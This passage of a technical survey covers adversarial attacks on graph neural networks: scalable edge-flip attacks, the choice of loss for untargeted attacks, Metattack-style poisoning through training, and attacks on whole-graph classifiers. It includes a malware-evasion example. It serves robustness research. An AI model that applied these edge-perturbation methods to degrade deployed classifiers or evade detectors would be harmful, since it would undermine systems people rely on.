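3. Drop the pairs whose variables the projection has reduced to zero, and draw new random pairs to replace them. If more than half of the block is still above zero, drop the lowest-valued pairs until half of the block is free.
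4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for most of the attack, then keep the block fixed and fine-tune its variables with a falling learning rate.
5. Go back to the round with the highest loss and draw the final flips from its variables, as in PGD.

The attack keeps promising pairs in the block and repeatedly replaces the rest. GR-BCD, a greedy version, also draws random blocks, but in each round it immediately flips the few pairs with the best gradients in the block.

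PR-BCD used 0.9 GB of graphics memory on PubMed with blocks of 2.5 million pairs, and 4.3 GB on OGB-arXiv with blocks of 10 million. On Products, the main constraint was the model's own memory use, because training a three-layer GCN already took about 30 GB. Geisler and colleagues ran the attack on a 32 GB card by recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them.

For attacks on single nodes, they scaled up to the Papers100M graph, using less than 3 GB of memory. This required a different victim model, PPRGo, which combines a node's information with that of a limited number of relevant nodes in a single step instead of passing it along edges layer by layer.

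Restricting the attack to random blocks did not weaken it on small graphs. The next table gives the accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML after attacks with a budget of 10% of the edges. Each attack used a loss that suited it.

| Attack | Pairs considered in each round | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.7% |
| Greedy | all | 64.1% |
| GR-BCD | random block | 62.2% |
| PGD | all | 66.2% |
| PR-BCD | random block | 64.5% |

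Using a small block weakened the attack more on larger graphs, though running the attack for longer partly made up for it. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly what a model achieves when it ignores the edges. Products has about 3 trillion pairs of nodes, and 500 rounds with blocks of 10 million pairs can examine at most one pair in 600. Many different sets of flips must therefore do serious damage. It also follows that the flipped edges had large gradients only relative to the other pairs the attack drew. A defender who ranked all 3 trillion pairs by gradient could find many with larger gradients that the attack never examined.

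The greedy attacks in the table did slightly better than their relaxed counterparts, although they cannot easily undo a flip. Geisler and colleagues conclude that for a standard GCN, the gradient at a whole edge predicts the effect of flipping it very well. This did not hold for GDC, a variant that first replaces the graph with a smoothed one, linking each node to others that random walks from it often reach. In direct attacks, again with a 10% budget, the greedy GR-BCD lowered the GCN's accuracy to 61.9% and the relaxed PR-BCD lowered it to 63.5%. On GDC, the relaxed attack was clearly stronger, lowering accuracy to 64.5%, compared with 70.3% for the greedy one.

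PR-BCD also did better than SGA, the subgraph attack from the previous section, at attacking single nodes. On OGB-arXiv, when each attack could flip a quarter as many edges as the target had neighbours, PR-BCD succeeded against 92% of targets and SGA against 58% with a GCN as the victim. SGA computes its flips on a linear surrogate, while PR-BCD used the GCN itself. When the victim was also linear, the rates were 91% and 83%, so much of the difference on the GCN seems to come from using a surrogate. Geisler and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from SGA's restriction to a small subgraph.

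*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts this method to multigraphs, in which several edges can join the same two nodes. PGD would need a variable for every combination of an edge and a node, so the adapted attack optimises only a sample of edges and, for each edge, a sample of nodes. *EvA*, which uses evolutionary search instead of gradients, notes that computing gradients in random blocks is an approximation on top of the usual relaxation.

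### Why cross-entropy favours nodes that are already wrong

An untargeted attack adds up a loss over many nodes, so the choice of loss determines which nodes get the budget. Let p_c be the probability that the model gives to class c at some node, z_c the node's score for that class before the softmax, and y the true class. The derivative of cross-entropy, −log p_y, is then −(1 − p_y) for the true class's score and p_c for any other. The node's contribution to the edge gradient g_uv is therefore

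(1 − p_y) × (Σ_{c≠y} q_c ∂z_c/∂a_uv − ∂z_y/∂a_uv), with q_c = p_c/(1 − p_y).

The weights q_c add up to 1, so the second bracket measures how much the edge raises the scores of the wrong classes, on average, relative to the true class. The factor in front depends only on how confident the model is in the true class. It is 0.01 for a node that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence, and 0.99 for a node whose true class gets a probability of 1%. The second node counts 99 times as much as the first, even though it is already misclassified and attacking it further cannot lower accuracy.

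In an attack on a single node, this factor multiplies the gradients of all pairs equally, so it does not affect their ranking. The greedy attacks in the previous section could therefore use cross-entropy without this problem. In an untargeted attack, the factor differs between nodes and can change which edge the attack flips.

A large cross-entropy gradient may reflect a misclassified node nearby rather than an edge whose flip would change any prediction. This also matters to a defender, because unattacked graphs contain misclassified nodes too and so will have large gradients of this kind.

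Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, describe the problem as a vicious circle. In their example, removing one edge lowers the predicted probability of one node's true class from 0.7 to 0.2, and lowers the same probability for its neighbour to 0.6. The first node is now misclassified and the second is still classified correctly, so the next flip should target the second. But cross-entropy gives the first node a gradient factor of 0.8 and the second only 0.4. Another flip at the first node lowers its probability further and raises its factor again.

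They express the bias as a factor of 1/p_y rather than 1 − p_y because they differentiate with respect to the probability instead of the score. The probability changes with the score at the rate p_y(1 − p_y), and multiplying that rate by 1/p_y gives 1 − p_y.

### Losses that spend the budget elsewhere

Several other losses avoid this bias to different degrees.

- The margin loss is the negative of the classification margin, so it gives every node the same weight.
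- The Carlini–Wagner loss, adapted from an attack on image classifiers, equals the margin loss until the node is misclassified and then stays constant.
- Masked cross-entropy is ordinary cross-entropy averaged over only the nodes that are currently classified correctly.
- The tanh-margin loss applies the function tanh to the margin loss. This function is steep near zero and flat far from it, so nodes near the decision boundary, where the margin is zero, get the most weight.
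- Liu and colleagues' loss is −p_y, which is cross-entropy without the logarithm.

The next table shows how much each loss rises when the margin falls slightly, calculated exactly for two classes at different values of p_y. The scale of a loss is arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Loss | p_y = 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
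| Margin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh margin | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |
| −p_y | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Geisler and colleagues argue that a good loss should ignore misclassified nodes and give more weight to correctly classified nodes the closer they are to the boundary. They prove that attacking nodes in the resulting order is optimal if the attacked nodes do not influence each other and the number of flips a node requires depends only on its margin and grows with it. This holds because, if an attacker targets a node with a large margin and skips one with a small margin, switching to the skipped node takes no more flips and still produces one error. Real graphs satisfy the assumptions only roughly, since a flip often affects several nodes.

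Cross-entropy fails the first requirement and the Carlini–Wagner loss fails the second. Masked cross-entropy meets both with two classes, but not always with more. For example, one node might have class probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, and another 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, with the true class listed first. The first node is closer to the boundary but has the smaller factor, 0.5 compared with 0.6.

### What the tests of losses found

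Geisler and colleagues attacked a one-layer GCN on a directed version of PubMed, where each flip affects exactly one node, to see which nodes the attack targets. With cross-entropy as the loss and a budget of 1% of the edges, much of the budget was used on nodes that were already misclassified. On some graphs, accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost completely, even though the cross-entropy kept rising. The effect was weaker with two or three layers and undirected edges, because each flip then also affects other nodes.

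They also compared the losses on a standard GCN. The table shows its accuracy on Cora-ML, which was 82.7% before the attack.

| Loss | Greedy, 5% budget | Greedy, 10% | PGD, 5% budget | PGD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.1% | 73.6% | 76.7% | 72.0% |
| Margin | 75.1% | 69.6% | 77.8% | 73.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 75.7% | 70.9% | 78.4% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 71.3% | 64.1% | 76.0% | 73.6% |
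| Tanh margin | 71.7% | 65.3% | 72.6% | 66.2% |

With a 10% budget, the greedy attack lowered accuracy by 18.6 points when it used masked cross-entropy and by 9.1 points when it used ordinary cross-entropy. Only the loss differed between the two attacks, so the choice of loss alone roughly doubled the drop in accuracy.

With PGD, however, masked cross-entropy was hardly better than ordinary cross-entropy because of the projection. When a node becomes misclassified, the flip variables responsible stop receiving gradient, but the projection keeps subtracting μ from them. They shrink until the model classifies the node correctly again, the gradient returns, and the cycle repeats. The Carlini–Wagner loss has the same problem. A greedy attack avoids it because it keeps the flips it has made. The tanh margin still gives weight to nodes just past the boundary, so PGD pushes them well past it before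 turning to others.

The best loss also depends on the model being attacked. Geisler and colleagues applied the flips found on the GCN to a model that combines neighbours more robustly. With PGD and a 10% budget, flips found with cross-entropy lowered that model's accuracy to 74.5%, while flips found with the tanh margin lowered it only to 75.8%.

### The Gradient Debias attack

Liu and colleagues used their loss in a greedy poisoning attack called GraD (Gradient Debias). GraD retrains a linear surrogate after every flip, then computes the gradient of the loss on the unlabelled nodes. The attacker does not know these nodes' labels, so GraD uses the surrogate's predictions on the original graph instead.

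The researchers checked for the bias on Cora and Citeseer by measuring the overall size of the edge gradients each node produces. With cross-entropy, nodes with low confidence produced the largest gradients. With −p_y, nodes with medium confidence did, as the formula p_y(1 − p_y) predicts. The researchers then compared GraD with Meta-Self, which uses cross-entropy. The table shows the accuracy of GCNs trained on the altered graphs, with a budget of 5% of the edges.

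| Graph | No attack | Meta-Self | GraD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7% | 75.8% | 71.4% |
| Cora-ML | 84.0% | 76.2% | 75.0% |
| Citeseer | 69.9% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Pol.Blogs | 95.4% | 75.8% | 69.5% |

GraD was stronger on all four graphs. It also did better in seven of eight tests on two other types of graph neural network. The exception was GraphSAGE on Pol.Blogs, where accuracy was 66.0% after GraD and 64.1% after Meta-Self. Graphs altered by GraD had fewer nodes with very low confidence than those altered by Meta-Self, which suggests that GraD did spread its budget more widely.

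These results fit the explanation but do not isolate the effect of the loss, because Meta-Self differentiates through the surrogate's training, whereas GraD takes an ordinary gradient after training. Geisler and colleagues changed only the loss, so their comparison is stronger evidence that cross-entropy wastes budget, although it did not include −p_y.

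## Poisoning attacks that differentiate through training

Zügner and Günnemann's attack, usually called Metattack, differentiates through the whole training run, so it accounts for how flipping an edge changes later training. The min-max attack leaves this effect out.

### One optimisation problem inside another

A poisoning attacker wants to

maximise L_atk(f_θ*(A′, X)) over A′, with at most Δ flips,

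where θ* minimises L_train(f_θ(A′, X)) over θ.

The victim solves the inner problem by training on the altered graph, and the attacker solves the outer one. Training uses only the labelled nodes, 10% of each graph in the experiments, but the attacker wants errors on the other nodes. The attacker doesn't know those nodes' true labels and can't compute the loss on them, so Zügner and Günnemann try two substitutes for that loss.

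- Meta-Train raises the loss on the labelled nodes, because a model that can't fit its training nodes will probably do badly elsewhere too. The reverse doesn't hold, since an overfitted model can have a low training loss and still make many errors on new nodes.
- Meta-Self trains a surrogate on the original graph, predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes, and raises the loss on those nodes as if the predictions were correct. The surrogate's training still uses only the real labels.

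### How Metattack picks an edge

The surrogate is the same linear GCN as Nettack's, softmax(Â²XW). For Meta-Self, the attack runs as follows.

1. Train the surrogate on the original graph and save its predicted labels.
2. Draw new random weights and train the surrogate on the current graph for T steps, storing the weights after each step. The main experiments used T = 100.
3. Compute the attack loss with the final weights.
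4. Differentiate this loss with respect to every entry of A, going back through the prediction and all T training steps. The result is the meta-gradient.
5. Convert the meta-gradients into flip scores and flip the allowed pair with the highest score.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Metattack takes its name from meta-learning, where researchers tune the settings of a training procedure by differentiating through it. The attack treats the graph as one of these settings and changes it to make the trained model perform worse. A 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 399 edge flips, so the attack retrains the surrogate 399 times after the initial run.

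### The two paths of the meta-gradient

Suppose the surrogate trains by plain gradient descent with learning rate α:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − α ∇_θ L_train(θ_t, A).

Let s_t be the derivative of the weights θ_t with respect to one entry a_uv. Differentiating both sides gives

s_(t+1) = s_t − α (H_t s_t + c_t), with s_0 = 0.

Here c_t is the derivative of the training gradient with respect to a_uv when the weights stay fixed. H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, so H_t s_t accounts for the changes that earlier steps have already made to the weights. The recursion starts at zero because the random initial weights don't depend on the graph. After T steps, the meta-gradient is

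g_uv = ∂L_atk/∂a_uv + ∇_θ L_atk · s_T.

The first term is the ordinary edge gradient, taken through the prediction with the trained weights held fixed. The second is the gradient through the learned weights. In practice, one backward pass through the stored training steps gives the meta-gradients of all node pairs, without a separate recursion for each.

A made-up example illustrates the second path. A model multiplies a node's neighbourhood average by a single weight w, which starts at 0. One training node has average 1 − a, where a is the weight of an absent edge, and one test node has average 1. Both have a target of 1. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.5. The edge doesn't affect the test node's average, so the first path contributes nothing. After two training steps, w = 0.75 and its derivative with respect to a is s = −0.25. The derivative of the test loss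 with respect to w is w − 1 = −0.25, so the meta-gradient is (−0.25) × (−0.25) ≈ +0.06. Adding the edge would raise the test loss because the model would learn more slowly.

After a third step, however, w = 0.875 and s = +0.125, and the meta-gradient becomes −0.02. The weight has begun to compensate for the training node's smaller average. Whether a flip looks useful can therefore depend on how long the surrogate is trained.

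### Cheaper approximations

Metattack requires second derivatives and has to store the full adjacency matrix and the weights from every training step. Zügner and Günnemann test two shortcuts.

The first-order approximation drops the second path and keeps only the ordinary gradient after training. The other shortcut adds up ordinary edge gradients over the whole training run, holding the weights fixed at each step:

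g_uv ≈ Σ_t [λ ∂L_train/∂a_uv + (1 − λ) ∂L_self/∂a_uv].

L_self is the loss with predicted labels. A-Meta-Train uses λ = 1 and A-Meta-Both uses λ = 0.5. This sum doesn't follow from the recursion. It is based on the idea that an edge is worth flipping if flipping it raises the loss on average throughout training. Using the sum saves memory, but it doesn't save much time because it still requires a gradient for every pair at every step.

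### How much damage Metattack does

The table shows the share of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on a graph altered with a 5% budget. "True labels" is the attack with access to the correct labels of the unlabelled nodes. Nettack, which here attacks a random node at each flip, finished within three days only on Citeseer.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Pol.Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
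| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| DICE | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Nettack | – | 31.9% | – |
| First-order | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8% | 31.9% | 11.9% |
| A-Meta-Both | 20.7% | 28.6% | 19.8% |
| Meta-Train | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Meta-Self | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |
| True labels | 21.0% | 34.2% | 25.6% |

Meta-Self raised the error rate on Cora-ML by almost half. On Citeseer, it left the GCN less accurate than a logistic regression that ignores the edges. Knowing the true labels helped only on Pol.Blogs, so the attacker loses little by relying on predicted labels.

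The first-order attack had almost no effect, even though it also retrained the surrogate after every flip. Most of Metattack's effect must therefore come from the part of the gradient that passes through the trained weights.

Meta-Self's advantage over Meta-Train is less certain. With a 10% budget, Meta-Train did more damage on Cora-ML (37.3% against 34.5%) and on Pol.Blogs (28.7% against 26.1%). Shortening the surrogate's training to 10 steps weakened Meta-Self on Citeseer and Pol.Blogs but raised the error rate on Cora-ML to 29.7%.

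Researchers still use the attack on newer systems. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes poisoning tests on language models that take graphs as input. In these tests, the component that turns graph data into tokens trains on graphs altered by Metattack or Nettack.

### The damage is in the weights

In another experiment, Zügner and Günnemann altered 25% of the edges in Cora-ML. They trained one model on the original graph and another on the poisoned graph, then tested each model on both graphs.

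| Graph used for prediction | Trained on original graph | Trained on poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 52% |
| Poisoned | 83% | 40% |

The poisoned graph barely affected a model trained before the attack, which fits Meta-Self's weak result against Xu and colleagues' fixed GCN. A model trained on the poisoned graph can't be repaired by restoring the original edges and has to be retrained.

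*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) states that poisoning is generally more damaging than evasion. The table can't establish this, because Metattack selected these flips for their effect on training, and an evasion attack with the same budget would have selected different ones.

### What the flipped edges look like

About 81% of Meta-Self's flips on Cora-ML added edges, and most of those joined nodes from different classes.

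| Flip | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edge added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edge removed | 15.3% | 3.9% |

Zügner and Günnemann looked for other patterns that might explain the damage or help a defender. They compared the added edges with ordinary ones by the distance between the two nodes before the attack, the nodes' degrees, and the edge's betweenness centrality (the share of the graph's shortest paths that use the edge). None of these measures clearly separated the two groups. The attack tended only slightly to connect nodes that were far apart and had few neighbours. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) reports a similar result for an attack on methods like DeepWalk, where neither degree nor centrality could identify the altered edges.

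The class labels don't explain the damage either. DICE chooses all its flips by class, yet it raised the error rate on Cora-ML by only 1.4 points, while Meta-Self raised it by 7.9. Zügner and Günnemann left open what makes Metattack's edges so destructive.

### Most flips touch a labelled node

Part of the answer is which nodes the flips touch. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (a version appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2022) reports that Metattack's flips on Cora cluster around the training nodes. With a budget of 20% of all edges, the flips between pairs of training nodes outnumbered the original edges between them.

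*Revisiting Graph Adversarial Attack and Defense From a Data Distribution Perspective* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (Yoon, In and colleagues, 2024) also report counts of the flips by type. Both studies used a 5% budget and labelled 10% of the nodes. Yoon and colleagues' counts are averages.

| Attack and graph | Both nodes labelled | One labelled | Neither labelled |
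|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack, Cora (Li) | 13 | 238 | 2 |
| PGD, Cora (Li) | 70 | 172 | 3 |
| Metattack, Citeseer (Yoon) | 4.5 | 177.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD, Citeseer (Yoon) | 4 | 54 | 121.5 |

In a graph with 10% of its nodes labelled, about 81% of all node pairs contain no labelled node, but Metattack made fewer than 1% of its flips among these pairs.

The two studies disagree about PGD, probably because they computed its loss on different nodes. Li and colleagues found that attacks using the training loss concentrate on training nodes, while attacks using predicted labels concentrate on test nodes. The exception is Metattack, which concentrates on training nodes even when its loss covers only unlabelled ones.

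Yoon and colleagues trace this to the path through the weights. The training loss covers only labelled nodes, so in a two-layer model c_t is zero at every training step if neither end of a pair is within two hops of a labelled node. Then s_T is also zero, and the second path contributes nothing. Only the first path remains, and the failure of the first-order attack suggests that it contributes little.

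They checked this explanation in several ways. The part of the gradient that passes through the prediction was about equally large for all three types of pair, while the part that passes through training was much larger for pairs with a labelled node. When they fixed the surrogate's weights, the attack flipped more edges between unlabelled nodes but became weaker. Labelling more nodes also spread the flips out.

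Li and colleagues found that with half of Cora's nodes labelled, Metattack's flips were distributed about as evenly as the original edges. With 90% labelled, it targeted the remaining test nodes. The attack lowered accuracy by 11.9 points with 10% of nodes labelled, by 4.2 points with 50% and by 14.3 points with 90%. PGD attacked the training nodes at all three labelling rates and had almost no effect at 90%.

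They explain the pattern as a distribution shift. A GCN learns what a typical neighbourhood looks like for each class, so it fails if training and test nodes have different kinds of neighbourhood. The attacker can create this difference with the fewest flips by altering the smaller group. In the Cora test with 10% of nodes labelled, Metattack's 253 flips came to about one per training node, on a graph where nodes have about four neighbours on average. Spread evenly over all nodes, the same flips would change only 0.2 edges per node.

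### Concentration helps the attacker until the labels change

*Black-box Gradient Attack* tests whether concentration itself causes damage by comparing two versions of DICE on Cora, one that flips edges anywhere and one that flips them only at training nodes. The two did about equally well at low budgets, but with a budget of 50%, the concentrated version produced a 56% higher error rate. The same researchers later found that restricting Metattack to flips that touch a training node did not significantly change its strength, while forbidding those flips made it much weaker.

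But the attack then depends on the victim training on the nodes the attacker expected. Classifiers usually have a second labelled set, the validation set, for choosing settings such as when to stop training. Swapping the two sets restored most of the GCN's accuracy on poisoned versions of Cora:

| Budget | Usual training set | Sets swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.6% | 81.2% |
| 20% | 55.9% | 80.5% |

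The swap works only if the attacker doesn't anticipate it, because an attacker who knew which nodes the victim would train on could target those instead.

The researchers also designed BBGA, an attack that doesn't need to know the training set. It guesses labels by clustering the nodes, divides the nodes into five groups and trains a surrogate on each group in turn. It adds up the five flip scores for each pair and rejects pairs whose scores vary too much between groups. BBGA spreads its flips widely, which makes them less effective when the attacker does know the training set. In Yoon and colleagues' tests with a 5% budget on Cora, BBGA lowered the GCN's accuracy from 83.6% to 82.7%, while Metattack lowered it to 76.9%.

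### Training a better surrogate

Yoon and colleagues regard the concentration as a missed opportunity, since Metattack hardly ever considers flips between unlabelled nodes. Their attack, Metacon, therefore adds a loss on unlabelled nodes to the surrogate's training. It makes a second copy of the graph with some edges dropped at random and trains the surrogate to give each node similar predictions in both copies. One version, Metacon-S, also pushes the predictions for different nodes apart. Metacon-D instead keeps the predicted probabilities for each class varied across nodes, which avoids comparing all pairs of nodes. On Cora, Metacon-S needed 22.4 GB of memory, Metacon-D 6.3 GB and Metattack 5.5 GB.

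Metacon-D lowered the GCN's accuracy to 75.3% on Cora and 63.9% on Citeseer, a modest improvement on Metattack's 76.9% and 65.9%. Covering the unlabelled nodes isn't enough by itself, because a loss that trained the surrogate to reconstruct the graph's edges weakened the attack on Citeseer, leaving accuracy at 70.2%. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the added loss must serve the same goal as the victim's training.

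Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) try to make the surrogate's gradients useful against a wider range of victims. In *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks*, they argue that an ordinary classifier loses information about which nodes are close together in the graph. Their method, SRLIM, penalises the surrogate if nodes that are similar in the original graph have dissimilar hidden vectors. It measures similarity along the shortest path between two nodes, taking their features into account.

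SRLIM chooses flips using the procedure from EpoAtk, an earlier attack that generates several candidate flips and evaluates them instead of relying on the largest gradient, which can be misleading. The next table gives error rates with a 5% budget and a GCN as the surrogate. ChebNet is a graph neural network with a different kind of layer from the GCN's.

| Attack | Cora, GCN victim | Cora, ChebNet victim | Cora-ML, GCN victim | Cora-ML, ChebNet victim |
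|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 20.6% | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Meta-Self | 26.8% | 24.3% | 21.9% | 21.2% |
| EpoAtk | 29.6% | 24.0% | 28.4% | 19.5% |
| SRLIM | 30.8% | 25.1% | 29.4% | 19.6% |

SRLIM improved slightly on EpoAtk in every column. But on Cora-ML, its large lead over Meta-Self disappeared when the victim was a ChebNet, even though SRLIM was meant to help attacks transfer. EpoAtk's strength is uncertain, since it lowered accuracy on Cora by less than one point in Yoon and colleagues' tests.

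### A teacher that changes with the graph

Meta-Self assigns each unlabelled node a single predicted class before the attack and never updates it. *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, AAAI 2026) argues that a single class hides the surrogate's uncertainty and that the labels become outdated as the graph changes. The paper's untargeted gray-box attack, MetaDist, replaces the fixed labels with the predicted probabilities of a second model.

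This second model, the teacher, first trains on the original graph. Before each flip, another model, the student, trains on the current graph. The teacher then takes one gradient step, using the student's final training gradient, and both models predict the unlabelled nodes. MetaDist uses the meta-gradient to choose the flip that should most increase the difference between their predictions. The teacher takes only one step because full retraining would make it match the student, but without any update it would be poorly suited to the altered graph.

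The attack measures disagreement at each node by the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ_c q_c log(q_c/p_c),

where q_c is the student's probability for class c and p_c is the teacher's. Like GraD's loss, it avoids the bias of cross-entropy towards nodes that are already misclassified. With two classes, the size of a node's gradient is proportional to q(1 − q), as in GraD, multiplied by the gap between the two models' log-odds. If the teacher gives a class a probability of 0.99, the gradient is largest when the student gives it about 0.4. The attack therefore keeps pushing a node for a while after the student has changed its answer. This fits Peng and Xu's finding that MetaDist caused confident errors, while GraD's errors were mostly close to the decision boundary.

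They also credit the larger gradients that their loss produces. That part of the explanation is doubtful, because multiplying a loss by a constant scales every flip score equally and doesn't change which edge the attack flips.

The table gives the accuracy of a GCN trained on the altered graph, with a 5% budget.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pol.Blogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 72.1% | 95.2% | 85.6% |
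| Meta-Self | 75.2% | 68.3% | 77.6% | 80.6% |
| AtkSE | 77.2% | 65.2% | 76.0% | 75.4% |
| Metacon-D | 76.9% | 65.4% | 76.4% | 78.8% |
| GraD | 69.5% | 60.5% | 74.4% | 79.9% |
| MetaDist | 67.2% | 57.6% | 68.1% | 73.8% |

AtkSE tries to stabilise the meta-gradient by combining gradients from slightly altered graphs and earlier steps. MetaDist was the strongest attack on all four graphs. The choice of divergence mattered most. Accuracy on Cora was 75.0% with the ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence and 68.4% with the reverse divergence but a fixed teacher.

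The ranking of the older attacks is less reliable. GraD clearly beat Metacon-D on Cora and Citeseer in Peng and Xu's tests, but Yoon and colleagues found Metacon-D ahead on both. GraD left accuracy on Cora at 69.5% in Peng and Xu's tests, compared with 76.8% in Yoon and colleagues'. Differences between test set-ups can thus be larger than the gains reported for new attacks.

MetaDist's surrogate and the main victim were also two-layer GCNs. On Cora, MetaDist lowered the GCN's accuracy by 15.5 points and that of a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, by 5.8 points.

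## Attacks on classifiers of whole graphs

A classifier of whole graphs gives each graph one label, so the attacker has only one label to change, and every edge can contribute to it. *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a malware detector that classifies a graph built from a program. An attacker could change some of the graph's edges to make the detector label the program as harmless. All the attacks in this section are evasion attacks.

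The attacker must also avoid changing the graph's correct label. Removing a bond turns a molecule into a different substance, whose correct label may be different. The experiments on molecules below include no check for this, so some of the predictions counted as errors may be correct.

### The gradient through a readout

Let h_w be the final vector of node w, and let r be the vector that the readout produces from all of them. The edge gradient is then

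g_uv = Σ_w (∂L/∂r) · (∂r/∂h_w) · (∂h_w/∂a_uv).

In an attack on a graph classifier, the sum covers every node whose vector the edge affects, rather than only the target's vector as in an attack on a single node. The type of readout determines how much each node contributes.

- A sum readout passes the same signal, ∂L/∂r, back to every node.
- A mean readout divides that signal by the number of nodes. This shrinks all gradients equally, so the ranking of pairs stays the same.
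- A max readout takes each number in r from the node with the highest value, and only that node receives a gradient for it. If r has 16 numbers, at most 16 nodes receive any gradient. The gradient also gives no warning that a flip could make a different node the highest.

The sum readout can make pairs hard to tell apart. With one layer, no ReLU and no degree normalisation, the gradient in an undirected graph is

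g_uv = (∂L/∂r) · (m_u + m_v),

where m_u and m_v are the messages that the two nodes send. If all nodes have the same features, all messages are equal and so are all the gradients. Further layers create some differences, because nodes then send messages that reflect their surroundings.

Since there is only one output, cross-entropy's bias towards misclassified nodes does not arise, just as in an attack on a single node.

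The graphs are also small. NCI1, a collection of molecules tested against cancer cells, has about 30 atoms per molecule, which makes 435 pairs of nodes, compared with 3.7 million in Cora. Memory is therefore no obstacle, and an attacker who can run the classifier could try every flip. Two flips can be chosen in 94,395 ways and three in 13.6 million, so the gradient saves much more work when the attacker can flip more edges.

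### GradArgmax on whole graphs

Dai and colleagues tested GradArgmax on 1,500 random graphs, each made of one, two or three separate pieces. The classifier had to count the pieces. The attacker could add or remove one edge, provided the true count stayed the same.

The next table gives the classifier's accuracy. A "round" is one step of message passing. The genetic search does not use gradients. It keeps a population of 100 altered graphs, measures the classifier's loss on each, and recombines and modifies the best ones over ten generations.

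| Nodes | Rounds | No attack | Random flip | GradArgmax | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 3 | 98.2% | 92.3% | 64.6% | 39.1% |
| 15–20 | 5 | 99.1% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 85.9% |
| 40–50 | 3 | 96.2% | 78.6% | 64.8% | 55.7% |
| 40–50 | 5 | 97.9% | 85.7% | 75.5% | 42.5% |
| 90–100 | 3 | 97.5% | 74.1% | 66.2% | 63.2% |
| 90–100 | 5 | 98.2% | 82.8% | 68.1% | 61.1% |

The genetic search did more damage than GradArgmax in all twelve combinations of graph size and rounds that Dai and colleagues tried. In three of them, GradArgmax was no better than a random flip. The smallest graphs have at most 190 node pairs, so a search that can test about 1,000 graphs has a good chance of finding the best flip. GradArgmax missed many flips that would have worked, although it had come close to the best possible deletion in the node experiment.

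Dai and colleagues suggest that the readout is the cause, because it sends gradient to every node and makes most entries look similar. This is plausible, because when the flip scores are nearly equal, a small error can change which pair ranks first.

However, the test graphs probably made the problem worse. Wan, Kenlay and colleagues, who reused these graphs in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021), report that every node had the same feature, the number 1. The first round of the network, as Dai and colleagues write it out, therefore gives every node the same vector. With two rounds, a pair's gradient depends only on how many neighbours its two nodes have. Molecules contain different kinds of atoms, so gradients on molecular graphs should vary more.

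The comparison with the node experiment is also imperfect, because the attacker there had far fewer flips to rank.

### GRABNEL tests flips instead of estimating them

Wan and colleagues compared a gradient attack with their own method, GRABNEL, on real data. GRABNEL submits altered graphs to the classifier and uses the returned probabilities, so it needs no weights or gradients.

1. Make several copies of the graph, flip one random edge in each, and submit them. Record the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the true class.
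2. Describe each copy by counting local patterns, such as how many nodes of a certain type have a certain set of neighbours.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the attack's loss from these counts and estimates its own uncertainty.
4. Search for flips that the regression rates as promising, submit them, and update the regression with the results.
5. After a fixed number of queries, keep the best flip and repeat from the altered graph. Stop when the classifier makes a mistake or the queries run out.

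This approach is called Bayesian optimisation. Like the greedy loop, it commits to one flip at a time, but it can later flip an edge back.

The white-box gradient attack chose flips greedily by gradient size. It was tested on a GCN with a max readout and a graph isomorphism network (GIN) with a sum readout. A GIN adds up the neighbours' vectors without dividing by degree and then applies a small neural network. The data sets contain networks of film actors (IMDB-M), protein structures (PROTEINS) and networks of co-authors (COLLAB). The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs.

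| Victim and data | No attack | Random search | Gradient attack | GRABNEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, IMDB-M | 50.5% | 47.4% | 39.3% | 45.2% |
| GCN, PROTEINS | 71.7% | 19.5% | 50.6% | 10.8% |
| GCN, COLLAB | 79.7% | 67.0% | 36.7% | 35.4% |
| GIN, IMDB-M | 48.9% | 40.4% | 37.6% | 38.2% |
| GIN, PROTEINS | 70.5% | 23.2% | 11.9% | 10.7% |
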